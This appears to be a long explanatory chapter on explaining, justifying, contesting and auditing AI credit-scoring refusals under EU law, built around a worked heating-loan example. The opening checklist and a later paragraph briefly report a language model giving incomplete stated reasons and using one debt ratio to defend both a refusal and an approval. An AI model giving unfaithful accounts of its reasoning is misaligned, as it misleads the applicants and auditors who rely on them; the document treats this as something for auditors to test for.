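3. Vary the inputs that are likely to change before the next application, such as income and time in the job, and state the range in which the advice holds.
4. Repeat the calculation with another reasonable comparison group and another method. If a factor changes direction, the bank must be able to say which difference in the question caused it.
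5. Compare the letter with the figures, using the checks for supplied factors, direction and the largest factor, whoever or whatever wrote the text.
6. If a language model made the recommendation, change facts that its reasons do not mention and run it again on many applications. A consistent shift in its decisions means that the stated reasons are incomplete.
7. Have someone with no stake in the outcome choose the cases for these tests.

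## Explaining, justifying and contesting a decision

An explanation can pass all these tests without showing that the bank was right to refuse the loan, because it only describes what caused the output. A *justification* gives reasons why the decision was lawful and correct: a rule the bank may apply, the facts that fall under it, and the reasoning that leads from these to the refusal. Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people affected by a decision need both, but most explanation methods omit the justification.

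### Two cases that separate explanation from justification

Suppose the bank's neural network takes 45 points off the applicant's score because she is a woman. Without the deduction she would have 629 points, enough for the loan. An accurate attribution puts her sex near the top of the list, and the matching counterfactual is "If you were a man, we would have approved the loan." Rerunning the network with that one change shows that the explanation is faithful. It also gives her strong evidence that the refusal was unlawful, because EU law forbids lenders to treat women less favourably than men.

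Few lenders would use an applicant's sex as an input. A more likely problem is an input such as part-time work, which is more common among women. A faithful explanation would name part-time work, but the applicant could not tell from it whether the refusal was lawful. A neutral criterion that puts women at a disadvantage is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The lender might have to show, for instance, that part-time workers default more often than full-time workers with the same income, and an explanation of a single score does not contain that evidence.

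In the opposite case, the refusal is sound and the explanation is wrong. The heating loan would cost the applicant €250 a month before interest, raising her debt payments from €640 to €890, or 42% of her income. If the bank has a written limit of 40% for all customers, it has a good reason to refuse her at any score. But suppose the bank relies on LIME for the refusal letter and gives her short time in the job, fourteen months, as the main reason. LIME's simple formula fits the network badly around her case, and the network would have given her almost the same score after five years in the job. She may now wait a year and apply again, only to be refused again.

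The bank was entitled to refuse the loan, but it has not explained the procedure "actually applied" to her data, as the Court of Justice requires for automated decisions. It also can't simply replace the false reason with the 40% limit. If the loan officer never looked at the limit, it was not the bank's actual reason, even though it could have been. To rely on the limit, the bank would at least have to show that it refuses everyone above 40%, including people with a score of 700.

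### Górski's argument that applicants need a justification

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, uses credit scoring to argue that the right to an explanation must include a legal justification. He relies on the Consumer Credit Directive, because he thinks Article 86(3) of the AI Act rules out the Act's own right for credit scoring. The argument has four premises, of which he numbers the first three:

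1. "Explanation" is a technical term that grew out of the needs of AI developers, who use explanations to find faults and improve models.
2. Consumers need knowledge they can act on, so that they can understand the system and protect their interests.
3. Neither the raw results of explanation methods nor a bare notice that the bank used AI gives them that knowledge.
4. The directive gives consumers the right to express their view and ask for a review, which they cannot use without arguments against the decision.

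He concludes that "explanation" in the law must be read broadly to include the reasons for the decision. Otherwise, lenders would comply only formally and consumers would gain nothing, a result he calls a regulatory fiction.

Górski supports this with a distinction from the philosophy of science. The *context of discovery* is how someone reached a conclusion, and the *context of justification* is how they defend it. People expect a judge to give the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not a report of their brain activity or passing thoughts during the hearing. Górski also compares the credit score to an expert's opinion. A Polish court may follow an expert's opinion, and usually does, but it cannot justify its judgment merely by citing that opinion. He thinks a bank likewise should not be able to justify a refusal merely by citing a score.

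The premise about the word's origin is true for computer science but not for law. The Court of Justice defined the GDPR's right to an explanation by its purpose, which is to let people challenge a decision. This supports Górski's broad reading, but it also means that lawyers need not accept the developers' meaning.

The premise about knowledge people can act on combines two needs. A refused applicant may want to get the loan next time or to overturn this refusal, and these goals can require different information.

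The premise about technical results is the weakest. Górski cites studies, some of them his own, in which lawyers were unsure what to make of LIME and SHAP results. In one study, the lawyers saw passages of text in which the software had marked the most relevant fragments, which is quite different from a borrower reading three reasons in a letter. Górski himself writes that a technical explanation can reveal that a model discriminates by age, which a person could then use in court. The evidence shows that raw results are not enough, but applicants may still need the information in them.

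An applicant also can't check a justification without knowing what drove the output. In the bank's case, the rule that turned the applicant's data into 584 points is inside the model. A letter that cites responsible lending and her debts may sound convincing even if the network penalised her sex. In the earlier experiment, a language model used the same debt ratio to defend both a refusal and an approval, which shows how easily this can happen.

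The comparison with courts also supports this reply. A court that must explain why it accepts an expert's opinion needs to know how the expert reached it. An appeal court can apply the same public law to the same facts, but an applicant has no access to the model. Kolářová and Schmude quote the statement that "accountability requires justification and justification requires explanation".

Górski is less opposed to technical methods than his title implies. He suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case file and the results of explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to limit errors. The draft's accuracy would still depend on whether those results are faithful.

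### What a justification would contain

For Górski, a justification sets out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that the consumer and a supervisor can follow. He would leave out formulas and numerical weights. He also draws on the European data protection authorities' guidelines, under which controllers should state which categories of data they use and why they are relevant. Relevance matters in credit law because the directive limits the assessment to relevant and accurate information about the consumer's financial and economic circumstances.

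Kolářová and Schmude separate *local* justifications, which defend one decision, from *global* ones, which defend the system as a whole. To justify the heating loan decision locally, the bank would say that it lends from 620 points, that she has 584, and that the officer found no reason for an exception. To justify the system globally, it would explain why it deducts points for a short time in a job. If 14 of every 100 past borrowers with less than two years in their job defaulted, compared with 6 of every 100 others, the bank could cite those figures. After the German SCHUFA judgments, applicants may be unable to demand the global justification under the GDPR.

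They also want justifications to be open to argument. Their example is a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' prospects. One of their two information sheets gives arguments on both sides of whether a wrong classification could harm people. The other lists the ethical principles that the agency named for the system. They suggest adding a third sheet on whether the system meets those principles. A bank has little reason to publish arguments against its own model, so such a sheet would be more credible from a supervisor or a consumer organisation.

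### What a refused applicant needs to know

To contest a refusal, the applicant needs answers to six questions. Feature attributions and counterfactuals supply only some of them.

| Question | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | Best source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | No | No | Refusal letter and privacy notice |
| Which data did they use? | Partly: the inputs it lists | Partly: the inputs it changes | Copy of her data under Article 15 of the GDPR |
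| Were the data right? | No, but she can check any values it shows | No, but she can check any values it shows | Her own records |
| Which rule or threshold applied? | No | Partly: it gives one case above the threshold | Refusal letter |
| What would change the result? | Not reliably | Yes, for the stated change if all else stays equal | Counterfactual with its range, or the scorecard |
| Where can she complain? | No | No | Refusal letter |

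The longer refusal letter drafted earlier for the scorecard covers most of this, but it does not give her a full copy of her data. Only she can say whether the two late payments were hers.

Wachter and colleagues claimed in 2017 that counterfactuals could help people contest decisions, because they identify key variables behind the result. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines how far this holds and treats the ability to contest as central to a person's agency. The table suggests that counterfactuals help mainly with factual errors, such as counting someone else's late payments. If the two late payments were hers and she thinks it unfair to count payments that were two days late, the counterfactual gives her no argument against the rule.

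*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes *recourse*, changing one's circumstances to get a better result, from *contestability*, getting a wrong decision reviewed and corrected. Counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors can reveal that a model makes errors on cases similar to an applicant's, but the paper argues that this isn't enough to overturn the decision in her case. If the model refuses her but approves a similar applicant with slightly higher debts, it has made a mistake, but she can't tell which of the two decisions is wrong.

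The paper names three kinds of evidence that do warrant a reversal by the decision-maker's own standards. For the heating loan, they might look like this:

- **Incorrect feature values.** The bank recorded twelve late payments instead of two.
- **Neglected overruling evidence.** The applicant has paid off a debt of €300 a month since the bank collected her data, and nobody took this into account.
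- **Predictive multiplicity.** The software company could have chosen among several equally accurate models, and some of them would have given her more than 620 points.

An applicant who knows what the bank used can collect evidence of wrong data or neglected facts herself. She can't show predictive multiplicity, because only someone with the training data can build the other models. Predictive multiplicity is also the most debatable ground for contesting a refusal, because a bank has to pick one model, and some equally good model will often disagree about applicants near the threshold. It might be a better reason to have a second officer review the file than to reverse the refusal automatically.

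### A loan refused through an intermediary

Two decisions by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, show that an applicant may not be able to tell who decided on their application. The Garante adopted both on 7 October 2026, after a single complaint about a refused personal loan. Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds, she has to know* (2026), a research note by Kerry Thornhill, describes them.

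The applicant worked for Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company, and applied through a portal for a Deutsche Bank loan offered under Poste's BancoPosta brand. According to her complaint, the bank refused her and recorded her net income and the amount of her existing financial commitments on a shared platform. Her colleagues could see the entry if they handled loan files or used one post-office director's workstation.

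The Garante fined Poste €48,000 and the bank €33,000 for breaching the GDPR's rules on fair and transparent processing and on telling people how their data is used. The companies' agreements described each as processing data on the other's behalf, but the Garante found that both were controllers in their own right, so each privacy notice should have named the other company as a recipient. The bank has six months to revise its notice.

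The bank told the Garante that applicants receive only the final result, through Poste, and do not see the creditworthiness analysis. A free-text field lets the bank tell Poste the reason for a refusal so that Poste can pass it on. In this case, the field contained information from the credit information system, which exposed the applicant's finances to colleagues. A bank could avoid this by sending its reasons directly to the applicant.

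The decisions are about privacy notices, so they do not settle what an intermediary or a lender has to explain. The Garante did not find that anyone had made an automated decision, and it did not assess whether the applicant received adequate reasons. But a correct notice at least tells an applicant which company to contact. As Contestability points out, someone who knows only the intermediary's name will send her request to the company that did not make the decision.

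Both companies erased the applicant's data during the investigation, as she had requested. Someone who wants to contest a refusal should ask for a copy of their data before requesting erasure, since erasure can also remove the evidence of an error.

### Legal experts shown explanations of a refused loan

*The explanation dialogues* tested whether lawyers think explanation methods give applicants what they need. The researchers contacted about thirty experts on the GDPR and automated decisions. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

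The experts acted as in-house legal consultants for a fictional bank. The bank used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict risk from German credit data. The model was right in 81.5% of test cases, and the bank refused anyone whose risk score reached 0.5. The experts saw the cases of two refused customers. The model had classed both as high-risk, correctly for one and wrongly for the other.

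For each customer, every expert saw a *global* SHAP plot, which shows the inputs that matter most across all cases. They also saw two of three explanations of that customer's refusal: a local SHAP plot, two counterfactuals from DiCE, and a pair of if-then rules from the LORE method, one for the refusal and one for a different outcome.

| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Main reactions |
|---|---|---|
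| Global SHAP | 9 | Unclear, and no use for contesting a particular refusal |
| Local SHAP | 8 | Evenly divided on whether it helps people contest; too little to check lawfulness |
| DiCE | 6 | A small majority thought it suitable for contesting; inadequate for checking lawfulness and fairness |
| LORE | 4 | Ranged from "hardly helpful" to clearer than the rest; unclear how other changes would affect the result |

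One expert suspected the global plot was misleading, because it seemed to suggest that moving money from a savings account to a current account would affect the chance of a loan. Another thought local SHAP could at least show customers where to inquire further, so that they could contest a refusal without fully understanding it. A third wrote that the DiCE explanation "seems great to make a customer happy", since it shows how to improve one's creditworthiness, but that it did not help assess the risk of discrimination.

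Overall, the experts found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. They tended to prefer explanations of the individual case, with plain text beside or instead of the plots. In two interviews, participants argued strongly for adding a justification. One observed that most of these explanations don't contain the arguments a person would want to make. This agrees with Górski's view, although the same experts also wanted more detail about how individual inputs affected the result.

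The experts judged the explanations in much the same way whether the model had been right or wrong about the customer. This suggests that they held explanations to the same standard regardless of the outcome, which makes sense because a bank does not know which refusals are mistakes when it makes them. The experts were not asked to find the model's errors, so the result does not show that they would have missed them.

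The study can show which objections lawyers raise, but it had too few participants to show how common those objections are. Only four people saw LORE, so one more could have changed the result, and the "small majority" for DiCE came from a group of six. The researchers recruited through their own professional network, which favoured academics, and they acknowledge that some questions were leading. They also told participants to assume that the bank was truthful. That may be why the questionnaires revealed no concern about conflicts of interest, while one interviewee saw conflicts "in many dimensions". The main limitation is that the participants were lawyers, who can only guess what a borrower would understand.

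### Whether explanations help people find errors

Studies with other participants measure fairness and trust more often than the ability to find a mistake. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions alone, with an AI system, or with the system and a visual explanation of its bias. Those who saw the explanation made significantly fairer decisions than the other two groups, and their positive predictions were right more often. But the explanations did not significantly reduce automation bias, and they made the platform harder to use.

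That result suggests that telling people in the loan officer's position which groups a model treats badly can improve their decisions, even if they still trust the model too much in general. It does not show that an applicant could detect an error in her own case. She knows her finances better than the officer does, but she has no other cases to compare with hers.

Research on affected people mostly measures how fair they think a decision is. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which clear, individual reasons made people more likely to see a decision as fair, whether a human or a machine had made it. The reasons also narrowed the gap in perceived fairness between human and machine decisions.

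*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia) had earlier found such a gap in perceived fairness in two experiments on human and AI judges. A hearing and a more interpretable decision both reduced it. People seemed to rate human judges as fairer mainly because they believed them to be more accurate and thorough. A bank can use a well-written letter to make its decision seem more accurate and thorough without making it more accurate, so perceived fairness is a poor test of whether an explanation works.

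Almost all of this evidence comes from imagined cases. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of how organisations evaluate AI in the UK justice system, found no study of how an AI-assisted process affected people whose own cases had gone through it. People who only imagine losing a case give up nothing by accepting the result, unlike the woman in the example, who would still have no heating.

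### Whether explanations pacify people

If explanations make decisions seem fairer, they may also discourage people from contesting wrong ones. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026, reports a relevant experiment by University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case decided with AI assistance. One group learned how the AI worked, another how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

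On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The average intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. Both averages are still above the midpoint of 4, so people who received an explanation still leaned towards appealing on average.

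The researchers found that explanations raised trust by making the process seem fairer, and that feeling treated with respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the link. They present this as good news for the courts' legitimacy. The large role of respect is also the most worrying part of the result, because a court or a bank can treat someone respectfully and still get the decision wrong.

Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, warned of exactly this effect. He argues that the GDPR's right to an explanation is at risk of calming people with information that does not help them contest a decision. He gives several reasons:

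- Companies write and select the explanations themselves, and they have an interest in not being held to account.
- Since the judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, people can expect only information that a layperson can understand. Without technical details, outsiders can hardly check whether an explanation is true.
- Different methods can produce contradictory explanations of the same model, and in his view the law grants a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one.
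- A company that claims a trade secret can refer the matter to an overworked authority or court, and so gain time.

He also cites research showing that people value a fair procedure even when it does not affect the result. An organisation can exploit this by offering a pleasant procedure instead of a correct decision.

Metikoš is too pessimistic about whether the law requires accurate explanations, given the Court of Justice's words "actually applied". But he is right about enforcement, since an applicant who has only the letter can't prove that it is false. He proposes reading Article 86 of the AI Act as requiring readable models and as much access as possible for critical outsiders. A court would have to interpret the article's wording very broadly to require either.

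A fall in appeals may also be a good sign. Contesting a decision takes time and money and can end in disappointment, and many people who do it are wrong. An applicant who learns that her debts would take 42% of her income may reasonably conclude that the bank had a good reason to refuse her. Kolářová and Schmude think that justifications can make a hard decision easier to accept if the person shares the institution's aims. They cite a 2019 project in which people affected by a food-donation system helped to choose its priorities and became more willing to accept decisions that favoured someone else. However, they do not want acceptance to replace oversight, and they hold institutions mainly responsible for making correct decisions.

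The Dublin figures fit both readings because they do not separate correct judgments from wrong ones. To see why this matters, suppose a bank refuses 100 people, 20 of them wrongly, and a review corrects every error that someone contests.

| Refusal letter | Wrongly refused people who contest | Rightly refused people who contest | Total | Share who succeed | Errors nobody contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
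| No explanation | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Explanation that informs | 16 of 20 | 14 of 80 | 30 | 53% | 4 |
| Explanation that pacifies | 6 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 30 | 20% | 14 |

The informative explanation helps six more people correct an error, while the pacifying one leaves four more errors in place than no explanation at all. A bank that counts only complaints would miss this difference, because both explanations reduce the number of challenges from 50 to 30.

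The bank can tell an informative letter from a pacifying one by tracking the share of challenges that succeed. If challenges fall after the bank introduces a new letter but a larger share succeed, people are probably making better choices about when to object. If the share stays the same, the letter may just be putting people off. This check depends on an honest review, because a bank that rejects nearly every challenge will see a low success rate whatever its letters contain. A safer check is to have someone outside the lending department re-examine a random sample of the refusals that nobody contested. In the example, checking all 70 uncontested refusals would reveal 4 errors after the informative letter and 14 after the pacifying one.

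## What records must be kept and what an auditor can check

Anyone who re-examines old refusals has only the records that the bank and the software company kept. The AI Act requires both to keep records, but most of these describe the system rather than its individual decisions. The duties are in Chapter III, so they apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027, but not to older systems whose designs haven't changed.

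### What each party has to keep

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the July amendments did not change the logging and retention periods.

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period | What it can show about the heating loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Software company | Ten years after the system goes on the market | How the company built and tested the model |
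| Quality management documents (Article 17) | Software company | Ten years after the system goes on the market | Which procedures the company had promised to follow |
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26(6)) | Whichever company controls them | Six months | When the system ran and, depending on its design, what it received and produced |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Bank, which also notifies the supervisor of the results | None stated | Which harms the bank expected and how it planned to prevent them |

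The software company must write the technical documentation before it sells the system and keep it up to date. Annex IV requires the system's version, its general logic, the main design choices and what the model optimises for. It also requires a description of the training data, the accuracy for particular groups, signed and dated test reports, and the changes made over the system's life. An auditor could learn from this file that the company trained the network on loans from 2019 to 2025 and that the network makes more mistakes with people who are new in their jobs. The file has no information about individual applicants, such as the woman who wanted a new heating system.

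The quality management system is a set of written policies and procedures covering data management, testing, changes to the system, incident reporting and who in the company is responsible for each. These documents show what should have happened, so they are most useful when compared with records of what did happen. If the company's procedure requires a bias test after every refit and the file has no test report for the latest refit, the auditor can ask about the missing report.

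The ten years under Article 18 start when the system goes on the market, not when it is used for a decision. If sales begin in February 2028, the company may discard its documents in February 2038, even if the bank refused someone a month earlier. A substantial modification probably restarts the period, because recital 128 treats the modified system as a new one. Member states must arrange for the documents to remain available if the provider goes bankrupt. If the provider is outside the EU, the importer must also keep a copy of the instructions for use and the declaration of conformity for ten years.

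The bank carries out the impact assessment before it first uses the system. The assessment describes the lending process, how long and how often the bank will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks to them, the human oversight, and what the bank will do if something goes wrong. The bank has to update the assessment when any of this changes. If the bank named part-time workers as a group at risk in 2028 and never counted how many of them it refused, an auditor will want to know why. But the bank has limited incentive to do the assessment well, because Article 27 is not on the list of duties that carry the Act's €15 million fines.

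### Lighter rules for smaller companies and for banks

Amendments that the European Union adopted in July 2026 let SMEs (fewer than 250 employees) and small mid-caps (fewer than 750) supply the information listed in Annex IV in a simplified manner, on a form that the European Commission has to create. Both classes of company are also subject to financial limits. The amendments do not remove any items from the list.

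Every provider may scale its quality management system to its size, and the amended text lists small mid-caps among those that particularly benefit. SMEs without partner or linked companies may also meet some of the quality management requirements in a simplified way, an option the original Act gave only to microenterprises.

These changes matter for the refused loan because a small company could well have written the scoring software. A short form may be enough for a scorecard with 12 lines. For a neural network, the bank should use its purchase contract to ask for more than the form, since it must answer questions from applicants and its supervisor whatever the supplier's size.

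Banks have their own simplifications, which predate the AI Omnibus. A bank that builds its own system fulfils most of Article 17 by complying with the governance rules in financial services law. It must still meet the Act's requirements for risk management, post-market monitoring and reporting serious incidents. Banks also keep the technical documentation and logs as part of the files that financial services law already requires.

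### Reconstructing the refusal

Suppose the software company puts the neural network on the market in February 2028, and the bank refuses the loan on 3 May 2028. In September, the company refits the model and the bank switches to the new version. In January 2029, the applicant complains to the financial supervisor that the bank misjudged her. With complete records, an auditor could check the refusal in six steps:

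1. Find the log entry for 3 May. It shows that version 2.3 of the model gave her 584 points.
2. Compare the logged inputs with her application: €2,100 in monthly income, €640 in debt payments, fourteen months in the job and two late payments.
3. Run version 2.3 again on those inputs. If it does not return 584, then the log, the saved model or the software around it is wrong.
4. Look up the threshold in force on that day, which was 620.
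5. Read the officer's note and compare it with how the officer handled other files, including how often they departed from the recommendation.
6. Recalculate the explanation with the original method, comparison group and random seed, and check that the refusal letter matches it.

The AI Act guarantees very few of the records an auditor might need. Article 12 requires a system to be technically able to record events automatically, including those relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its sale, and letting deployers monitor its operation. For remote biometric identification, the article also lists minimum contents, such as the input data that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result, but it has no such list for credit scoring.

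The better argument is that a scoring system's logs have to contain at least the model version, the inputs and the score. The first purpose of logging includes spotting situations in which the system puts fundamental rights at risk, and nobody can do that from a list of dates and times. A software company could still argue that its logs need not contain inputs, because the legislators explicitly required them for only one kind of system. Even the better argument covers only what happens within the system. The threshold is the bank's policy and the reasoning is the officer's, so neither is naturally an event that the software records.

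| What the auditor needs | Does the Act require anyone to keep it for each decision? |
|---|---|
| Model version | Probably, as part of the log |
| Inputs and score | Probably, as part of the log, though a provider could dispute it |
| A working copy of the old model | No; Article 18 covers documents about the model |
| Threshold on the day | No |
| Officer's reasoning | No |
| The explanation and its settings | No; Article 86 requires an explanation on request, not a stored one |

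If both companies kept only the minimum, an auditor in January 2029 will find the log gone and version 2.3 overwritten. The technical documentation shows that the company tested the network properly, and the impact assessment shows that the bank planned for an officer to review each file. Neither shows whether the network's input listed two late payments or twelve, and the best surviving evidence of the score may be the applicant's refusal letter.

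Other laws fill part of the gap. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to document the information they use to assess creditworthiness, and the GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance. These duties should lead the bank to keep a record of what the applicant told it and what it looked up. The bank is less likely to keep a record of the data the network received, which would show a transfer error.

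A bank can close the rest of the gap cheaply by saving one short record when it decides:

> At 10:42 on 3 May 2028, model version 2.3 gave the application a score of 584, against a threshold of 620 under the credit policy of 1 March 2028. The inputs were saved as received. The main factors were late payments, time in job and existing debts, and the method, comparison group and seed used to identify them were saved. The officer read the payslips and bank statements, confirmed both late payments, considered the applicant's fourteen months in the job and saw no reason to approve the loan against the recommendation, so the loan was refused.

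The software can fill in everything except the officer's sentence. The bank also needs the software company to keep every version of the model used for real decisions, or to deposit a copy of each with a third party. A scorecard is easier to preserve because its table of points fits on a page.

### What six months of logs means for a later complaint

In this example, the bank could delete the log entry as early as 3 November 2028, more than two months before the complaint. Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting an explanation, and people often learn only later that a refusal was odd, for instance when another lender approves them.

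Six months is only the minimum, however. Article 26(6) requires the bank to keep logs for "a period appropriate to the intended purpose", and people dispute credit decisions long after six months. The ordinary limitation period for civil claims in Germany is three years. The AI Omnibus gives the AI Office five years to fine the companies it supervises, ten times the minimum retention period for the logs that would prove an infringement. A bank that deleted all its logs after six months would struggle to justify that period for lending, particularly since it must also keep the logs as part of its financial records, which usually have longer retention periods.

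The GDPR, however, does not allow a company to keep personal data for longer than it needs them, and a bank has less reason to keep the data of a refused applicant, who is not a customer. The bank can meet both its record-keeping and data protection duties if it bases the retention period on how long she has to bring a claim, stores the logs separately from its everyday customer files and restricts who can open them. If she complains, the bank should stop any automatic deletion at once.

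The duty to keep logs also depends on who controls them. If the scoring system runs on the software company's servers, the company may control the logs, and then Article 19 requires the company, rather than the bank, to keep them. Because the applicant deals only with the bank, the purchase contract should give the bank its own copy.

### Checks before the system goes on sale

The Act calls the check before sale a *conformity assessment*. For credit scoring, the software company carries it out alone, under a procedure called internal control. The company verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, uses the technical documentation to check the AI system against the Act's requirements, and confirms that the development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity.

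An outside check requires a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has approved for the task and that must have no commercial interest in the system. Notified bodies assess AI in certain regulated products and some biometric systems. The AI Omnibus added a list of the systems that these bodies can seek approval to assess, and biometrics is the only Annex III area on it. The first outsider to examine a credit-scoring system may therefore be a supervisor responding to a complaint.

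A bank can hire an independent auditor earlier, but that auditor has no powers under the Act and can see only what the contracts allow. The bank can provide its own lending records, but access to the training data and test reports has to come from the software company.

### What authorities can demand

The market surveillance authority, which for the bank is normally the financial supervisor, has the broadest access to the system. On a reasoned request, the software company must hand over everything needed to demonstrate conformity, and any logs it controls. Article 74(12) also gives the authority full access, remotely if necessary, to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data. The authority can see source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and has exhausted other ways of testing or found them insufficient. General product-surveillance law also lets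 it inspect premises without notice. Article 26(12) separately requires the bank to cooperate.

Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain, through the market surveillance authority, information created or maintained *pursuant to the Act*, in a machine-readable format. The market surveillance authority must request the information from the provider or the bank where necessary. In a discrimination case, an equality body therefore cannot use Article 77 to get records that the Act does not require, such as the threshold or the approval rate for women, and needs powers under national law instead. Under the article's unchanged third paragraph, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system when the documents are not enough to establish an infringement.

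The new Article 75a gives the AI Office the most detailed powers, though the Office does not supervise this bank. Its officials can enter premises, copy and seal records, and question staff. The Office can also order a company to give access to its systems and explain them, require it to keep data, and appoint outside experts. An order to keep data could prevent logs from being deleted after six months. A company that defies a formal demand risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

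Article 75a treats orders to explain a system and to retain data as additions to an ordinary market surveillance authority's powers, so the Act gives national authorities no equally explicit basis for issuing such orders. A bank's supervisor usually has similar powers under banking law, so the difference will matter more in areas such as education, where the authority may have no similar powers under earlier law.

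### Fines for misleading answers

Under Article 99(5), anyone who gives an authority or notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher of the two for large companies, but the lower for SMEs and, since the AI Omnibus, small mid-caps. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore pay up to €20 million, and a software company with a turnover of €20 million up to €200,000.

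An answer can mislead even if every number in it is right. On the scorecard, the applicant's debts lowered her score by 16 points, but their SHAP value is +14 because the average applicant loses more points for debt. If the supervisor asks whether the debts counted against the applicant and the bank replies only that their contribution was +14, the supervisor will probably conclude, wrongly, that they did not. The bank would be safer if it named the method and the comparison group in the same sentence as the number.

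The maximum fine for a misleading answer under Article 99(5) is lower than the €15 million or 3% for breaking Article 26, which includes the duty to keep logs. A bank that has lost its logs therefore risks a larger fine for admitting the loss than for inventing an answer, if only the invention is discovered. But an authority that discovers the invention is likely to discover the missing logs too. Article 99(5) covers only answers to authorities and notified bodies, so it does not apply to a false letter to the applicant.

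### Why auditors need figures for groups

So far, the auditor has checked one refusal. A bank can pass that check for every applicant and still treat women and men very differently. Suppose it decides on 1,000 comparable applications in a year and approves 120 of 400 women (30%) and 300 of 600 men (50%).

Each of the 580 people the bank refused may have received a letter with an accurate explanation that passes every test for faithfulness. No single letter can show the gap between men and women, because the gap only appears across all 1,000 decisions. Even someone who collected all the letters could get the wrong impression, since the bank refused more men (300) than women (280). To see the gap, the auditor also has to know about the people the bank approved.

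The next step is to ask whether chance could produce such a gap. Across both groups, the bank approved 42% of applicants. If women and men had the same prospects, the usual test statistic would be

z = (0.50 − 0.30) / √[0.42 × 0.58 × (1/400 + 1/600)] ≈ 6.3

A value above 2 is unusual, and 6.3 would arise by chance less than once in a billion samples. With a tenth as many applicants and the same approval rates, z would be about 2, so a small lender's figures may not be enough to tell whether a difference in approval rates is due to chance.

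A gap that is too large for chance still needs a cause. The auditor might split the applications by type of work:

| | Women approved | Men approved | Approval rate for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 60 of 100 | 270 of 450 | 60% |
| Part-time | 60 of 300 | 30 of 150 | 20% |
| All | 120 of 400 | 300 of 600 | 30% of women, 50% of men |

Within each type of work, the bank approves women and men at the same rate. The whole gap exists because the bank rarely lends to part-time workers and most of the women work part-time. The bank still has to justify treating part-time workers less favourably, for instance with default figures. The auditor would check those figures and ask whether another model of similar accuracy would leave a smaller gap. If women had been approved less often than men within the same type of work, the auditor would have had to search the other inputs for the cause.

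A common test of individual cases would have missed all of this. *ReasonX* (2026) changes only a protected characteristic, such as sex, and treats a changed outcome as initial evidence of discrimination that needs further investigation. The test suits direct discrimination, but in the example, changing only an applicant's sex from female to male does not change the outcome, because the model responds to her part-time work.

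*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* points out that if an applicant would have got the loan as a member of another group, that does not prove discrimination against her group as a whole. Similar results across groups also do not rule out that the model discriminated against her. An auditor who looks only at group figures could therefore miss a valid individual complaint.

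No single figure settles whether a model is fair, either. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, says that no criterion is both necessary and sufficient for fairness, and that auditors may not simply pick the most convenient test. A bank could equalise approval rates for men and women and then find that the women it approves default at a different rate from the men. The right comparison depends on the legal and moral question, so the auditor should choose it before seeing the results.

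Checks across many cases can also expose plain errors. A British trial used travel data to find families who had moved abroad and were still claiming child benefit. It wrongly suspected fraud in 46% of cases, according to a Guardian report shared by Ustun (2025). Officials could have accurately told each family that the travel data showed no return to the country, but it took a follow-up of many families to show how often those data wrongly suggested fraud.

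An auditor can also look for *fixed predictions*, which stay the same whatever changes the person is able to make. Ustun and colleagues studied these in work presented in July 2025, and one of their examples is credit applicants who can never get a loan. A refused applicant may read her letter as advice on what to improve, but the advice won't help if every change she could make leads to another refusal. Only someone who can run the model on many altered applications can find out whom this affects.

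### Who has the figures

The software company must test for potentially discriminatory impacts and include the results in the technical documentation. But it tests on its own data and may not know that the bank will refuse everyone who scores below 620. The same scores can produce a large gap between men's and women's approval rates with a cutoff of 620 and a small one with a cutoff of 570. Measuring the bank's gap requires data on its own applicants and decisions, but the Act does not expressly require the bank to count approvals by sex. The bank's general duty to monitor the system adds little, because a bank fulfils it by following financial governance rules.

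Most lenders know an applicant's sex from the identity card. Data on ethnicity and religion are harder to use, because the GDPR gives them special protection. The new Article 4a of the AI Act lets providers use such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Deployers may do so under the same safeguards if the bias could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, but they have no obligation to run such bias tests.

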